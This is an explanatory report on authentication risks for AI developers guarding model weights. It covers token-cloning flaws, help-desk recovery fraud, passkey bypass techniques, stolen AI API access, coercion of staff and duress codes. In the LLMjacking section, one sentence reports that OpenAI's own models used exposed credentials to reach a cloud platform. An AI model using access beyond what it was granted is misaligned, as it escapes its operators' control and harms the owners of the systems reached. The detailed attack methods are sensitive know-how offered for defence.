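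Infineon told Roche in July 2024 that it had a working patch, which makes the random disguise as large as the numbers it protects. But it had made no public statement about the attack by March 2025, according to Roche's conference talk *EUCLEAK* (2025). His slides list patched software for Infineon's newer chips but none for the oldest family, which includes the YubiKey's chip. They also list new Common Criteria certificates, several marked "Vulnerable ECC Library". Certifiers may have approved the flawed software again, or the certificates may have covered it alongside a patched version.

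Yubico was already replacing Infineon's software with its own when Roche contacted the company in April 2024. It released the new firmware, version 5.7, in May, and Roche found that tokens running it resisted the attack. Older YubiKeys cannot be upgraded, because Yubico does not allow firmware updates in case they introduce a vulnerability. Yubico rated the problem as moderate and did not set up a replacement programme, so older tokens stay vulnerable for as long as their owners use them.

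Roche nevertheless advises people to keep using affected tokens, and Yubico agrees. Phishing works from anywhere and against thousands of people at once, whereas copying a token requires an attacker to get hold of it. Somebody who replaced an old YubiKey with codes sent by text message would avoid a rare attack but become vulnerable to a common one. The advice is right for people choosing between an old token and a weaker kind of login, but an AI developer that expects spies to target its staff can afford new tokens.

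No attacker is known to have used EUCLEAK. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation in its assessment, which appears in GCVE's *CVE-2024-45678* (2024). But CISA made that assessment on the day Roche published, so it provides little evidence about any later attacks. A careful attacker would also leave little trace beyond a new case on the token.

### Detecting a copy by counting signatures

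FIDO2 has a way to detect copied tokens. The token adds one to a counter at each login and includes the number in the signed message. The website stores the last number it received and checks that the next one is higher.

Suppose the counter is at 40 when somebody copies the token. The copy logs in three times, sending 41, 42 and 43. When the owner next logs in, the original token sends 41. This is lower than the 43 the website last received, so the website can detect that two devices are using the same key. Roche recommends that it then refuse the login and lock the account.

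A copied token works normally until the owner next logs in, so the alarm comes late. If the owner is an engineer who logs in every morning, the attacker has less than a day, or longer if the engineer is on holiday. Even less than a day may be enough time to copy files.

Locking the account is important because the owner's counter also goes up with each failed attempt. If the website only refuses the login, the owner will probably try again. In the example, the website refuses 42 and 43 from the original token but accepts 44, and the owner forgets about the failed logins.

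Yadav and Seamons point out that an attacker who has the original token can also defeat the counter by running it forward before giving the token back. The copy can then log in with the unused numbers below the original's, and these logins look normal. When the owner next logs in, the website receives a higher number than it expected and accepts it. Any later login from the copy would set off the alarm, so the attacker's secret access lasts only until the owner logs in. Yadav and Seamons propose an improved detection method that a token's firmware could use.

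In practice, websites made poor use of the counters. Yadav and Seamons simulated a copied token on ten popular services and got results from seven, because two rejected their virtual token and a third test had technical problems. Login.gov, the US government's login service, did not detect the copy, and Facebook just reloaded the page. The other five showed error messages, none of which mentioned copying. Shopify, for example, told users it could not connect to the security key and invited them to try again.

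The researchers then showed GitHub's message, which said only that security key authentication had failed, to 80 people in an online survey. None of them thought of an attack. They suggested dust in the USB port, a wrong password or a computer that needed restarting. Only 32 of the 80 used a hardware key, but even an expert probably could not have guessed the cause from that message. An employer can set up its login server to alert the security team, which is better than warning the user.

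### The RSA breach: tokens that nobody touched

In March 2011 attackers put a huge number of SecurID tokens at risk without touching any of them. These tokens, made by the security company RSA, displayed a new code, usually every 60 seconds. Each token calculated its codes from the time and a secret number called a seed, which was installed at the factory. The customer's server used its own copy of the seed to calculate the code and check what the user typed. Anyone else with the seed could calculate the same codes.

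The attackers got into RSA's network by emailing employees a spreadsheet that contained malware. In an open letter to customers, RSA said the attackers had taken information related to SecurID. RSA was confident that this information did not allow a successful direct attack on customers, but conceded that it could weaken their logins as part of a broader attack.

Less than three months later, RSA confirmed that attackers had used the information in an attempted attack on the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, which said it had stopped them. In a letter that appears in Finextra's *RSA offers to replace all SecurID tokens following corporate hack attacks*, RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, insisted that this did not reflect a new vulnerability in SecurID. The tokens had worked as designed, but the design required someone to keep a list of secrets, and customers had reason to worry about who now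 had it.

RSA did not say publicly at the time what the attackers had taken. The evidence that they took seeds is indirect but fairly strong. Ullrich (2011), in *Lockheed Martin and RSA Tokens*, reasoned that the attackers appeared to have imitated a token and so could predict its codes. Darknet (2011), a security blog, reproduced an Ars Technica report in which unnamed sources close to RSA said the breach had compromised seeds. Channel Insider's *RSA to Reissue SecurID Tokens* noted that the decision to replace tokens supported the same conclusion, since new tokens have new seeds.

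Coviello withheld details on the grounds that they would have helped the attackers. The Ars Technica report objected that the attackers evidently knew what to do already, so the silence misled only the customers. This objection is persuasive about the original thieves, though other criminals could have learned something from the details. Customers still needed to know that they might be relying on only one factor, because a SecurID login was about as strong as its PIN or password once the seed was stolen.

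About 40 million tokens were in use, and replacing them was slow and expensive. RSA offered new tokens to companies that used theirs to protect intellectual property and internal networks, and extra monitoring to companies with many consumers, such as banks. Lockheed Martin alone replaced 45,000 tokens, according to Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack*. RSA's parent company, EMC, spent $66 million on replacements and monitoring, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *EMC spends $66 million to clean up RSA SecureID*. In *Written Testimony*, Coviello (2011) told Congress in October 2011 that he knew of only one attack that had used the stolen information, and that the target had reported it as unsuccessful.

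A FIDO token creates its own key pairs at registration, so someone who stole the manufacturer's records would find no login secrets in them. The manufacturer does install one secret, an attestation key, which lets a token prove its make and model. A large batch of tokens, perhaps 40,000, shares the same key. A thief who obtained it could make counterfeit tokens that pass as genuine when someone registers them, but could not use it to get into existing accounts. Yubico says that an attacker could extract the key from an affected YubiKey using the EUCLEAK flaw.

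## Getting around the token: sessions, enrolment and account recovery

An attacker who wants an engineer's account does not have to copy her token. It may be easier to persuade her employer to register a different one, or to wait until she has logged in and steal what the server sends her browser afterwards. Security engineers call the exchange in which a server sends a challenge and a device signs it the login ceremony. Four other things also decide who gets into the account:

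- Enrolment links a device to the account, either when the employer first opens it or later, when the user adds another device.
- Fallback lets the user log in by a weaker method, such as a password and a texted code, when the usual one is unavailable.
- Recovery restores access for someone who has lost every registered device.
- The session is the period after a login in which the server accepts requests without asking for another signature.

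### Why the weakest route matters most

An attacker needs only one of these routes to work, so strengthening the others may achieve very little. Suppose that over a year an attacker has a 0.1% chance of defeating an engineer's token and a 5% chance of persuading the help desk to replace it. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.999 × 0.95), or about 5.1%. A perfect token would reduce this only to 5%, while halving the chance of persuading the help desk would reduce it to about 2.6%.

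In this example, the account is about as strong as its weakest route, but an account with several about equally weak routes is weaker than any one of them. If five routes each have a 2% chance of failing, the attacker has a 9.6% chance of getting in through at least one of them.

The weakest route also depends on the attacker. A criminal on another continent can phone the help desk but cannot take a token from a desk drawer, while a night cleaner can do both.

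### When the help desk can replace a token

Companies need some form of account recovery because people lose their devices. A FIDO2 key pair is usually called a *passkey*, whether it is stored on a hardware token, a laptop or a phone. *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (2026) says that one benefit of passkeys is that they make credential recovery unnecessary, but it also warns that a user who loses the device loses the passkey. The benefit therefore applies only to forgotten passwords. Some password managers protect against device loss by copying passkeys between the user's devices through a cloud service, but the account then depends on the security of that service.

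At a company where engineers can log in only with a hardware token, a caller might give the help desk an engineer's name and staff number and say that her bag was stolen at an airport. If the agent deletes the old token from the account and reads out a temporary code, the caller can use the code to register a new token and log in as the engineer without ever having the original.

Nearly all callers who report a lost token are honest, which partly excuses an agent who is fooled by an impostor. If a company has 2,000 employees and 5% of them lose a token each year, the help desk takes 100 genuine calls a year and may go several years without a false one. The genuine callers are also in a hurry, and some are senior.

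In July 2025 the cleaning-products company Clorox sued Cognizant, which ran its help desk, alleging that Cognizant's staff had reset passwords and multi-factor authentication in August 2023 without checking who was calling. Clorox put its losses from the resulting attack at about $380 million. Cognizant replied that it had provided only limited help-desk services and was not responsible for Clorox's security.

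Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) found that compromised identities were behind 83% of the compromises it covered, and that attackers were moving from traditional phishing to phone calls. Identity compromise also includes stolen tokens, so we cannot tell from this figure how many attackers went through a help desk.

The company in the example could require engineers to collect a replacement in person, or have a manager who knows the engineer confirm the request by calling a number already on file. It could also send a warning to the engineer's phone and wait a day before activating the new token. Each of these measures locks honest people out for longer. To limit the disruption, the company could restore email at once but block the recovered account from accessing model weights until someone has properly checked the engineer's identity.

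The tokens are still worth having because they stop an attacker from phishing the whole staff with one email. An attacker who phones instead has to fool a help-desk agent about one engineer at a time. That limit is much less reassuring for a company with a few hundred engineers whose accounts are all valuable.

### Falling back to a password

Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026) ranked attacks on passkeys by difficulty in *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*. They rated two of the full account takeovers as easy, and both rely on the account still accepting a password. In one, a fake login page hides the passkey option or shows an error, and the user types a password instead. In the other, the attacker logs in with a phished password and registers their own passkey. Changing the password afterwards does not remove the attacker's passkey, so the victim may wrongly believe the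 problem is over.

The two easy attacks work remotely because they avoid the passkey, and both fail if the website requires the passkey as well as the password. Berladskyy and Aßmuth conclude that nobody can exploit FIDO2 remotely without first compromising the victim's computer. This holds for attacks on the passkey itself, but not for these two.

Windows Hello for Business, Microsoft's system for logging in to company accounts with a PIN, face or fingerprint, has had the same weakness. Smirnov showed in 2024 that a fake page could remove it from the list of login methods, leaving the user to log in with a password and a phone prompt or code. The attacker could then reuse the resulting session. Grafnetter (2026) recounts this work in *Pass-the-Passkey Family of Attacks*, a paper for the security company SpecterOps.

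An employer can switch off weaker login methods, and should do so for staff with access to model weights. But people who would have fallen back on a password will then call the help desk, so account recovery has to be secure enough to handle the extra calls.

Administrators can sometimes enrol a passkey for another person. Grafnetter notes that this is useful because a company can post a ready-registered token to a new remote employee. An attacker who controls a suitable administrator's account can use the same feature to add a passkey to a more senior person's account. Some services email the user when a passkey is added, but people often overlook these messages.

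### What the 2026 attacks on passkeys required

Grafnetter presented his research at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. His most serious finding was that Windows 11 was writing complete signed login responses to a log that any ordinary user of the computer could read. Some users with remote-access rights could also read it over the network. Exploiting this did not require malware on the victim's computer.

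A single-use challenge makes an old response useless only if the server records which challenges it has already accepted. Entra ID, Microsoft's login service for organisations, kept no such record. To handle large numbers of logins efficiently, it gave each challenge a signed expiry time and accepted any that had not expired. In Grafnetter's tests, a response worked for up to ten minutes after the challenge was issued. In that time, someone with a low-level account on a shared computer could read an administrator's response from the log and use it to sign in to the company's cloud services as that administrator. The login counted as phishing-resistant, and Microsoft's security products raised no alert.

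Grafnetter reported both flaws in January. In May, Microsoft began checking the signature counters of hardware tokens such as YubiKeys, which exposes a reused response because its count is out of date. Some Windows Hello passkeys always send a count of zero, so this check does not protect them. On 14 July, Microsoft released an update that truncates the signatures in the log, making them useless. An attacker now has to capture a response some other way, and Grafnetter acknowledges that anyone who can do that usually has simpler options, such as stealing the session. He rated the log flaw's severity 8.6 out of 10, while Microsoft rated it 6.5 and paid him $1,000.

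His other main attack needs malware on the victim's computer. The malware replaces the browser in telling Windows which website is asking for a signature, and it can name any website. Windows then displays its genuine prompt, and if the user approves it, the attacker gets a valid response. The malware can repeat the prompt until the user approves it, and a flaw that Microsoft had not fixed when the paper came out helps make the prompt look trustworthy. Grafnetter cites a 2024 study in which about 95% of participants approved a login to a different service after a misleading screen had disguised the request.

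GitHub ties each challenge to the browser session that requested it, so an attacker can't use a captured response on another computer. This doesn't help if malware can interfere with the victim's browser, because the attacker can start their own login and have the victim's device sign that challenge instead.

*Pass the Passkey*, from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes three attacks on passkeys that Google syncs between devices. Unit 42 tested Chrome on Windows. Google keeps the private keys encrypted on the user's computer, and only an isolated service on Google's servers is meant to decrypt them. The computer uses its own key, tied to its security chip, to show this service that it is a trusted device. All three attacks start with malware on that computer, but the malware needs only an ordinary user's rights.

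In the simplest attack, the malware gets the chip to sign a request to Google's service, which returns a valid login response without the user seeing anything. The response includes a bit that is 1 if the user entered a PIN or gave a fingerprint and 0 if not. GitHub rejected the login because the bit was 0. eBay asked for user verification but did not check the bit, so the attack worked there until eBay fixed this.

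The second attack exploits enrolment. The malware makes Google's service treat the computer as a new device, so the user has to enter a recovery PIN. Google delays one step of enrolment to avoid asking users for a PIN twice in a row, and during that delay the attacker can register their own key as the one that proves the user's presence. Google's service did not check that the new key came from secure hardware. The attacker could then log in to any of the victim's passkey accounts, even with the victim's computer switched off.

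The third attack also forces the computer to enrol again, but the attacker takes the master key that protects all of the user's synced passkeys. Chrome receives this key during recovery and holds it briefly in memory. Chrome also used to write the key to a log. Google stopped this after Unit 42 reported it, but still sends the key to the computer. The same key protects passkeys the user creates later, and Unit 42 found no way for a user to replace it if it is stolen.

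| Attack | What the attacker needs | Malware on the victim's computer? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake page that forces a password login | An account that accepts a password alone | No | Each service decides whether to allow this |
| Adding a passkey after phishing a password | An account that accepts a password alone | No | Each service decides whether to allow this |
| Reusing a response from the Windows log | An account that can read the log | No | Microsoft fixed the log and partly fixed reuse |
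| False request through Windows | The user's approval | Yes | Misleading prompts unfixed in July 2026 |
| Silent request to Google's service | A website that does not insist on verification | Yes | eBay now checks |
| Registering a false verification key | The user's recovery PIN entry | Yes | Unit 42 reports no fix |
| Taking Google's master key | A forced re-enrolment | Yes | Google removed it from the log but not from memory |

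Unit 42 points out that none of these attacks broke the cryptography, and Grafnetter still urges organisations to adopt passkeys as soon as possible. Berladskyy and Aßmuth agree that passkeys largely resist phishing, as claimed. For most people passkeys are the better choice, because malware that can misuse a passkey can also record a typed password, and passwords still have all their old problems.

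An AI developer has other options, though. Grafnetter recommends that people with valuable accounts use passkeys that cannot leave the device they were created on, and that employers use attestation to accept only approved models of authenticator. The attack on Google's master key would not have worked against such a passkey. The false request through Windows still would, so the developer also has to keep malware off its engineers' computers.

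### Credentials that work for whoever holds them

A session token is a bearer credential, so a system accepts it from anyone who presents it. Unlike the secret in a hardware token, a session token has to leave the computer each time the browser uses it, and a copy works as well as the original. Malware can copy it from the browser, and a fake login page can capture it as it passes through. Someone with the server's signing key may also be able to forge one.

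An API key is a bearer credential for software. As Unit 42 explains in a separate article on stolen AI access, many services let a user log in once and then create keys that programs can use without an interactive login. Unattended jobs need such keys because nobody is there to touch a token. But a company can require hardware tokens from all its staff and still have keys, many with no expiry date, that open the same systems from anywhere in the world.

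Unit 42 recommends replacing permanent keys with credentials that expire soon. If a thief runs up charges of $100,000 a day, a key that lasts an hour limits the loss to about $4,200, provided the thief has not also stolen whatever the program uses to obtain new keys. Short lifetimes protect secrets less well than they protect money, because a thief can copy a great deal of text or code in an hour.

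Binding a credential to a device makes copying it less useful. When the user logs in, the computer creates a key pair and keeps the private key in its security chip. The server issues a session token that lasts a few minutes, and renews it only if the chip signs a new challenge. A thief who copies the token to another computer can use it until it expires but cannot renew it. Under a stricter arrangement, the computer signs every request, so a copied token is useless by itself. Neither arrangement stops malware that stays on the computer and uses the chip to sign, which is how Unit 42's simplest attack on Google's passkeys worked.

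### Stolen access to paid AI models

Criminals have built a business on bearer credentials for AI models, a practice security companies call LLMjacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on cases handled by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The victims included banks, retailers, technology firms and transport companies. *LLMjacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that some victims had more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and that the total reached $1 million for some before anyone cut off the access.

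The thieves used API keys, cloud account credentials, access tokens for the code-hosting site GitHub and live session tokens. They found some in public GitHub repositories, where developers had published them by mistake, and stole others or got them by hijacking sessions. AI agents have also used exposed credentials. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its own models had done so.

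*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in several cases attackers switched on AI services that the company had never used, so a company did not have to be an AI customer to become a victim. Attackers can also steal computing power directly. SiliconANGLE describes an attacker who used an exposed GitHub token in April to run high-performance processors at a victim's expense.

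Some thieves use stolen keys to run models for themselves, and others sell access through services that pool many stolen keys. Sugue reports that one such service charged customers about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models and left a single victim with almost $1 million in costs. Unit 42 investigated similar resellers, many of which advertise on Chinese-language marketplaces. In some of its cases, a reseller was using an exposed credential within minutes, and the charges reached nearly $1 million before the victim contained the theft. Victims are unlikely to recover the money.

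The buyers cannot copy a model's weights this way, but they can get around the developer's rules about who may use it. The developer sees requests from a paying customer's account and cannot directly tell who wrote them. Unit 42 warns that foreign states could use resellers to collect a leading model's answers and train their own models on them. It gives no example of a state doing so, but a reseller that takes anonymous payments would be an obvious choice.

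These thefts happen so fast that people struggle to respond in time. Mandiant saw more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, or about 17 a second. CrowdStrike, another security company, described a May 2026 case in which an attacker with a long-term access key sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes (Business Standard, 2026). Revoking one key may not be enough, because one attacker in Google's report kept creating and deleting temporary accounts to avoid controls.

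Google recommends phishing-resistant logins, but these would not have stopped a program from using a key that a developer had already published. Google also recommends searching code repositories for exposed keys, restricting each key to particular models and setting spending caps, which address that problem more directly. A cap that takes effect automatically limits the loss even if nobody reads the alert in time. The account it limits must not be able to change it, because Unit 42 found that attackers with a privileged developer's login can remove billing limits and turn off the alerts.

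## Coerced staff and forced use of biometrics

An attacker who cannot steal an engineer's credentials or trick the help desk into replacing them can threaten the engineer. Coercion means using force, threats or legal compulsion to make an authorised person grant access. The resulting login is genuine in every technical respect, because the right person is present and using her own token, but she is acting against her will.

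Coercion differs from bribery, in which an engineer agrees to help, from deception, in which she does not know what she is doing, and from theft, which does not require her presence. Some cases begin as bribery and become coercion. For example, an engineer might accept money for a harmless-looking document, and the buyer might then threaten to tell her employer unless she supplies something more valuable. She may be too ashamed of the first payment to report the threat.

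### Why a fingerprint is easy to compel

To get a PIN, an attacker needs its owner to say or type it, and she can refuse, lie or be too frightened to remember it. She cannot hide or forget her fingerprint, and a strong enough attacker can press her finger against the sensor while she struggles or is unconscious. Afterwards, she cannot replace her fingerprint as she could a PIN.

Many biometric systems include a liveness check, which looks for signs that the sensor is reading a living body and not a photograph or a silicone mould. The check cannot test whether the person is willing, so someone who is being coerced still passes.

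The usefulness of a forced fingerprint depends on where the system compares it with the stored copy. A hardware token makes the comparison on the device, so the attacker needs the token as well as the finger. If an AI company locks its tokens in an office cabinet overnight, a gang that comes to an engineer's home at night cannot use her token.

If a company keeps its employees' fingerprints in a central database, any connected reader can check a finger against it, and the finger alone may be enough to gain access. The database is also a target. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management said hackers had stolen the fingerprints of about 5.6 million people.

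Storing the fingerprint on the token does not help if the attacker is holding the engineer and has both the token and the PIN. The attacker might then register a second fingerprint on the token and no longer need the engineer to use it.

### Two American rulings on forced thumbs

Police also compel people to unlock devices, and American courts disagree about when the resulting evidence can be used. Under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, nobody can be compelled in a criminal case to be a witness against themselves. A defendant who invokes this protection must show that a communication was compelled, incriminating and testimonial. A communication is testimonial if it conveys a fact or discloses information. Telling police a passcode generally counts as testimonial, but giving blood does not.

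*USA v. Payne* (2024), a case in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, involved a parolee whom California officers had stopped in his car. He refused to give them his phone's passcode. By his account, which the government accepted for the appeal, an officer then grabbed his thumb and used it to unlock the phone while he sat handcuffed in a patrol car. The phone contained a video of cash and suspected fentanyl.

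The court held that making Payne unlock his phone with his thumb was not testimonial. It relied on an old comparison, under which the law may let police make a suspect hand over the key to a strongbox but not reveal the combination of a safe, and it treated the thumb like the key. Using the thumb took no "cognitive exertion" by Payne, and the officer could have done the same if Payne had been unconscious. Payne argued that a fingerprint deserves the same protection as a passcode because it does the same job. The judges replied that the legal test is whether the police made him use the contents of his mind.

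In *United States v. Brown* (D.C. Circuit, 2025), decided in January 2025, a federal appeals court sided with Peter Schwartz, one of three men convicted over the attack on the US Capitol. An FBI agent could not remember how he had got Schwartz to unlock his phone, and the government conceded that the act was compelled. The court concluded that the agent had ordered Schwartz to open the phone and that Schwartz had complied with his thumb. This in effect told the agent that Schwartz controlled the phone and knew how to open it, including which finger to use. The judges compared this to a lie-detector test, in which a physical response reveals a thought.

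Sources differ on whether the two courts disagree. The Federalist Society's *Do Compelled Biometrics Violate the Fifth Amendment?*, written by defence lawyers, describes a conflict. The D.C. Circuit called its ruling consistent with *Payne*, because the Ninth Circuit had said the result might have been different if Payne had been made to choose the finger. Arnold & Porter's *When Your Fingers Do the Talking* (2025), a law firm's analysis, likewise treats the agent's instruction as the key difference.

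The outcomes are compatible, but the reasoning is less so. The D.C. Circuit thought that unlocking a phone helps show that its contents are authentic and belong to the person who unlocked it. The Ninth Circuit gave this little weight, partly because a phone can store several people's fingerprints. Together, the rulings also have the odd consequence that officers who seize a suspect's hand may be on safer legal ground than officers who tell him to unlock the phone.

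In March 2025 the US Army Court of Criminal Appeals upheld a decision to exclude the contents of a soldier's phone. The court found *Brown* persuasive, according to the Federalist Society article, though it relied mainly on military rules. State courts had split before either federal ruling. Oregon's highest court held that a biometric unlock was testimonial, and Minnesota's held that it was not.

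The privilege against self-incrimination would do little to protect an AI developer's secrets. The usual remedy for a violation is to exclude the evidence from trial, but by then the police have read it. The FBI photographed Schwartz's messages in February 2021, and he won his appeal almost four years later. President Trump pardoned him three days after that, according to *DC Circ. Cellphone Ruling Upends Law Enforcement Protocol* (Sulkowski, 2025). The privilege also covers only evidence against the person who is compelled. An engineer ordered by investigators to open her employer's systems usually could not invoke it on the employer's behalf, and companies have no such privilege.

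### Robbers and border officers

Giving a duress code instead of the real passcode can work against a robber, but it can be a crime if a police officer is making the demand. Welty's *Giving Police a Duress Code Instead of a Passcode to a Phone* describes the case of Samuel Tunick, an activist. US border officers stopped him at Atlanta airport in January 2025 and demanded his phone's passcode. He gave them a duress code, a feature of his phone's operating system, and the phone erased itself when an officer entered it.

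The officers let Tunick go, but ten months later a grand jury indicted him for destroying property to prevent its seizure, which carries up to five years in prison. Cleary Gottlieb's *Prosecution for Wiping Cellphone During Warrantless Customs Interrogation Highlights Risks at Border* (2026) calls the prosecution novel and the statute seldom used. Tunick argues that the officers detained and questioned him unlawfully. A magistrate judge heard that argument in July 2026 and had not ruled when Welty wrote. Welty doubts the view of some online commenters that Tunick was safe because an officer had typed the code, since the statute covers anyone who "takes any action" for the purpose of preventing a seizure. He compares Tunick to a traveller who stamps on his phone.

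A developer needs to give staff separate instructions for dealing with robbers and with police. An employee can lie to a robber, stall and secretly call the police without much legal risk. If the police make the demand, the employee may be entitled to refuse and ask for a lawyer, which would be little use against a robber. Travelling with a laptop that has never had access to sensitive systems helps in both situations, because an engineer then has nothing sensitive to hand over or erase.

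### What attacks on cryptocurrency holders can tell us

The best data on criminals who use violence to get past digital security come from cryptocurrency. People in the industry call these crimes wrench attacks, after a cartoon in which criminals defeat strong encryption by hitting the laptop's owner with a $5 wrench. CertiK, a company that audits the security of cryptocurrency software, counted 72 attacks in 2025, up from 41 in 2024, in its *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report*. CertiK (2026) counted 52 in the first half of 2026, up from 39 in the same period a year earlier.

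| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks counted by CertiK | 39 | 52 |
| In France | 10 | 33 |
| Everywhere else | 29 | 19 |
| Home invasions | 1 | 20 |
| Kidnappings | 12 | 16 |
| French government's own count for France | 45 | 77 |

France accounts for the whole increase. In the rest of the world, CertiK's count fell by about a third.

Even the French increase is probably smaller than it looks. CertiK's count more than tripled, while the interior minister's rose by 71%. CertiK includes only attacks it can verify from public information, so its French total was about 22% of the government's in early 2025 and 43% in early 2026. The two counts use different definitions, but CertiK may have heard about a larger share of the attacks in 2026.

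The jump in home invasions also depends on how CertiK sorts its cases. It files each attack under the main method of coercion, so an attack that begins at home can be counted in another category. In January 2025 kidnappers took David Balland, a co-founder of the wallet company Ledger, and his wife from their house in France and cut off one of his fingers. That case would naturally be filed under kidnapping. Still, sorting alone is unlikely to explain a change from 1 to 20.

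The totals change as cases come to light. The 2025 report's quarterly figures add up to 37 attacks for the first half of that year, which CertiK later raised to 39. The Block's *Crypto 'wrench attacks' on the rise* (2026) reported that CertiK had counted 34 attacks in 2026 by early May, but CertiK's July report lists 43 for January to April. CertiK's *Security Dashboard* (2026) still gave 39 and 52 for the two half-years on 21 November. Many victims never report an attack because they fear retaliation or would have to explain where the money came from.

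CertiK has a commercial reason to take these crimes seriously, as its July report ends by advertising security assessments for executives. Its figure of $124 million for early 2026 needs particular care because it includes both ransoms that criminals demanded but never received and money that the authorities froze.

A separate list kept by Jameson Lopp, an early Bitcoin developer, has lower numbers. Roberts (2025), in *Violent crypto robberies soar*, reported that it had 18 attacks in 2023, 24 in 2024 and eight in January 2025. CertiK has 41 for 2024 and nine for that January. Both lists show an increase, but they draw on many of the same public cases, so Lopp's adds only a little support to CertiK's. Lopp has an interest too, since he co-founded a company that stores bitcoin for customers, according to the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. He was also a target himself in 2017, when an extortionist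 made a false emergency call that sent an armed police team to his home.

### From cryptocurrency to model weights

CertiK's numbers cannot give us a rate of attacks on AI staff, because their situation differs from that of cryptocurrency holders. A person who keeps cryptocurrency at home can often transfer all of it alone, within minutes. The Record's *'Wrench' attacks against crypto holders appear to be on the rise* (2026) cites the researcher Lukasz Olejnik's point that no bank can stop or reverse the payment. An AI company can refuse, delay or notice a coerced engineer's request. Robbers would also struggle to sell stolen weights.

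The methods used to coerce cryptocurrency holders apply to AI researchers better than the statistics on those attacks do. CertiK describes criminals who combine leaked records with social media to learn where a target lives and who their relatives are. French authorities allege that one tax official sold criminals confidential information about cryptocurrency investors. AI researchers put their names on papers and their employers on their profiles, so choosing a target would be easy. The reward need not be enormous either. Roberts mentions a couple whom kidnappers held for three days over about $300,000 in bitcoin.

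There appears to be no well-documented case of anyone forcing an AI developer's employee to grant access to its systems. CertiK's reports contain none, but they cover only cryptocurrency.

The robbery of the Northern Bank in Belfast in December 2004 is a closer match. A gang took two bank officials' families hostage and sent the two men to work as usual the next day. That evening the officials let the gang take £26.5 million from the vault. Both men passed every check, and neither had a robber beside him for most of the day. The gang coerced two employees because it understood that one would not be enough.

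### What happens when the attacker knows about duress codes

A duress code is a second code that a person can enter under threat to raise a silent alarm, open a decoy account or erase the device. For access to model weights, a silent alarm makes the most sense, because erasing an engineer's laptop would not remove the weights from the developer's servers, and a thief could test decoy weights by running them.

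The simplest design gives each person one normal code and one duress code. It works well against an attacker who has never heard of it, but one who knows about it can demand both codes and enter one at random, which cuts the chance of an alarm to 50%. If the system allows another try, he can enter both and be certain of using the real one. Jeremy Clark and Urs Hengartner described such attacks in *Panic Passwords* (2008) and concluded that the two-password design is secure only under very narrow assumptions.

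The system's response can also reveal the alarm to the attacker. If the system blocks access, he knows at once that something is wrong, but if it behaves normally, he gets the access he wants unless help arrives first. A developer could make the system respond normally but slowly, as long as it is just as slow when there is no alarm.

The victim has to decide whether using the code is worth the risk. Suppose she believes that she has a 5% chance of being killed if she complies, a 2% chance if she uses the duress code and the attacker does not notice, and a 30% chance if he does. If *p* is the chance that he notices, the duress code is safer for her only when

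2(1 − p) + 30p < 5

which means that *p* must be below about 11%. An attacker who knows about duress codes can make her more afraid of using one. If his threats persuade her that the 30% is really 60%, *p* must be below about 5%. He does not need to be any better at noticing.

Deciding whether to use a duress code is even harder when attackers are holding an engineer's relatives somewhere else. The alarm brings the police to the engineer, but nobody knows where her children are. Even if the attacker beside her suspects nothing, his accomplices may react when he fails to return. Most parents would enter the real code, and the company that issued the duress code cannot reasonably expect otherwise. CertiK expects criminals to target relatives more often for this reason.

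False alarms also make duress alarms less effective. A company with 2,000 employees who each log in twice a day handles about a million logins a year. If one login in 10,000 triggers the alarm by mistake, the security team gets 100 false alarms a year. If real coercion happens once a decade, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. A guard tired of false alarms will probably just phone the engineer, who will say she mistyped because the attacker is listening.

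Some researchers have tried to detect fear, so that the victim does not have to choose. In 2010 Payas Gupta and Debin Gao proposed generating a cryptographic key partly from the user's skin conductance, which changes with sweating, so that a frightened person could not produce it. Their preliminary study of 39 people found moderate error rates. At the company above, even a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about 40 alarms every working day. The detector would also lock out an engineer who was nervous about a deadline. A real victim would be unable to do what the attacker wanted and would have no way to explain why.

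### Delays that leave the victim unable to comply

A developer can instead design its controls so that threatening one person is not enough. It can impose a waiting period on unusual requests, limit how much data leaves the building, allow access to weights only from the office, or divide a key between several people. CertiK recommends similar measures for cryptocurrency, including withdrawal delays and emergency freezes that do not depend on the threatened person. Limits on transfer speed can also create long delays. Copying a one-terabyte file of weights at 10 megabytes per second takes about 28 hours.

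A delay achieves little unless someone other than the engineer sees the request during it and can cancel it, preferably after talking to her in person, away from anyone who might be threatening her. In April 2026 kidnappers in Malaysia held a South Korean man for four days, long enough to wait out a 24-hour rule. If a single administrator can waive the delay, the attacker will target the administrator instead.

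These measures may protect the secret but put the victim in more danger. In October 2025 kidnappers in the United Arab Emirates tortured Roman and Anna Novak for access to a supposed $500 million in cryptocurrency. They killed the couple when the wallets turned out to hold much less. An attacker who faces a delay may likewise think the victim is lying, or hold her longer.

Giving in does not guarantee safety either. Two months later, attackers in Vienna tortured 21-year-old Danylo Kuzmin until he gave up the passwords to two wallets. They took about $200,000 and then killed him. CertiK describes both cases. Two killings cannot show which response is safer on average, especially since attackers who give up and leave get much less publicity than those who kill.

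Insurers seem to think such controls protect the assets. Roberts reports that AnchorWatch, which sells insurance against wrench attacks through Lloyd's of London, requires customers to make it one of the parties who must approve a transfer, and may impose time locks. Cover starts at 0.55% of the bitcoin's value per year. That price reflects the risk of losing bitcoin and doesn't measure how often customers get hurt.

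Delays can deter attackers from coercing staff only if the attackers know about them beforehand and believe in them. A developer could announce that no employee can export weights alone or quickly, without publishing how the system works. Decoys and silent alarms, by contrast, work best when the attacker has not heard of them.

A developer can also tell its staff in advance to do what an armed attacker says and to report it as soon as they safely can. It can promise not to punish anyone for complying, because an employee who expects to lose her job may not report the attack at all. If she does report it, the developer can revoke her credentials within minutes.

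## Leaked signing keys

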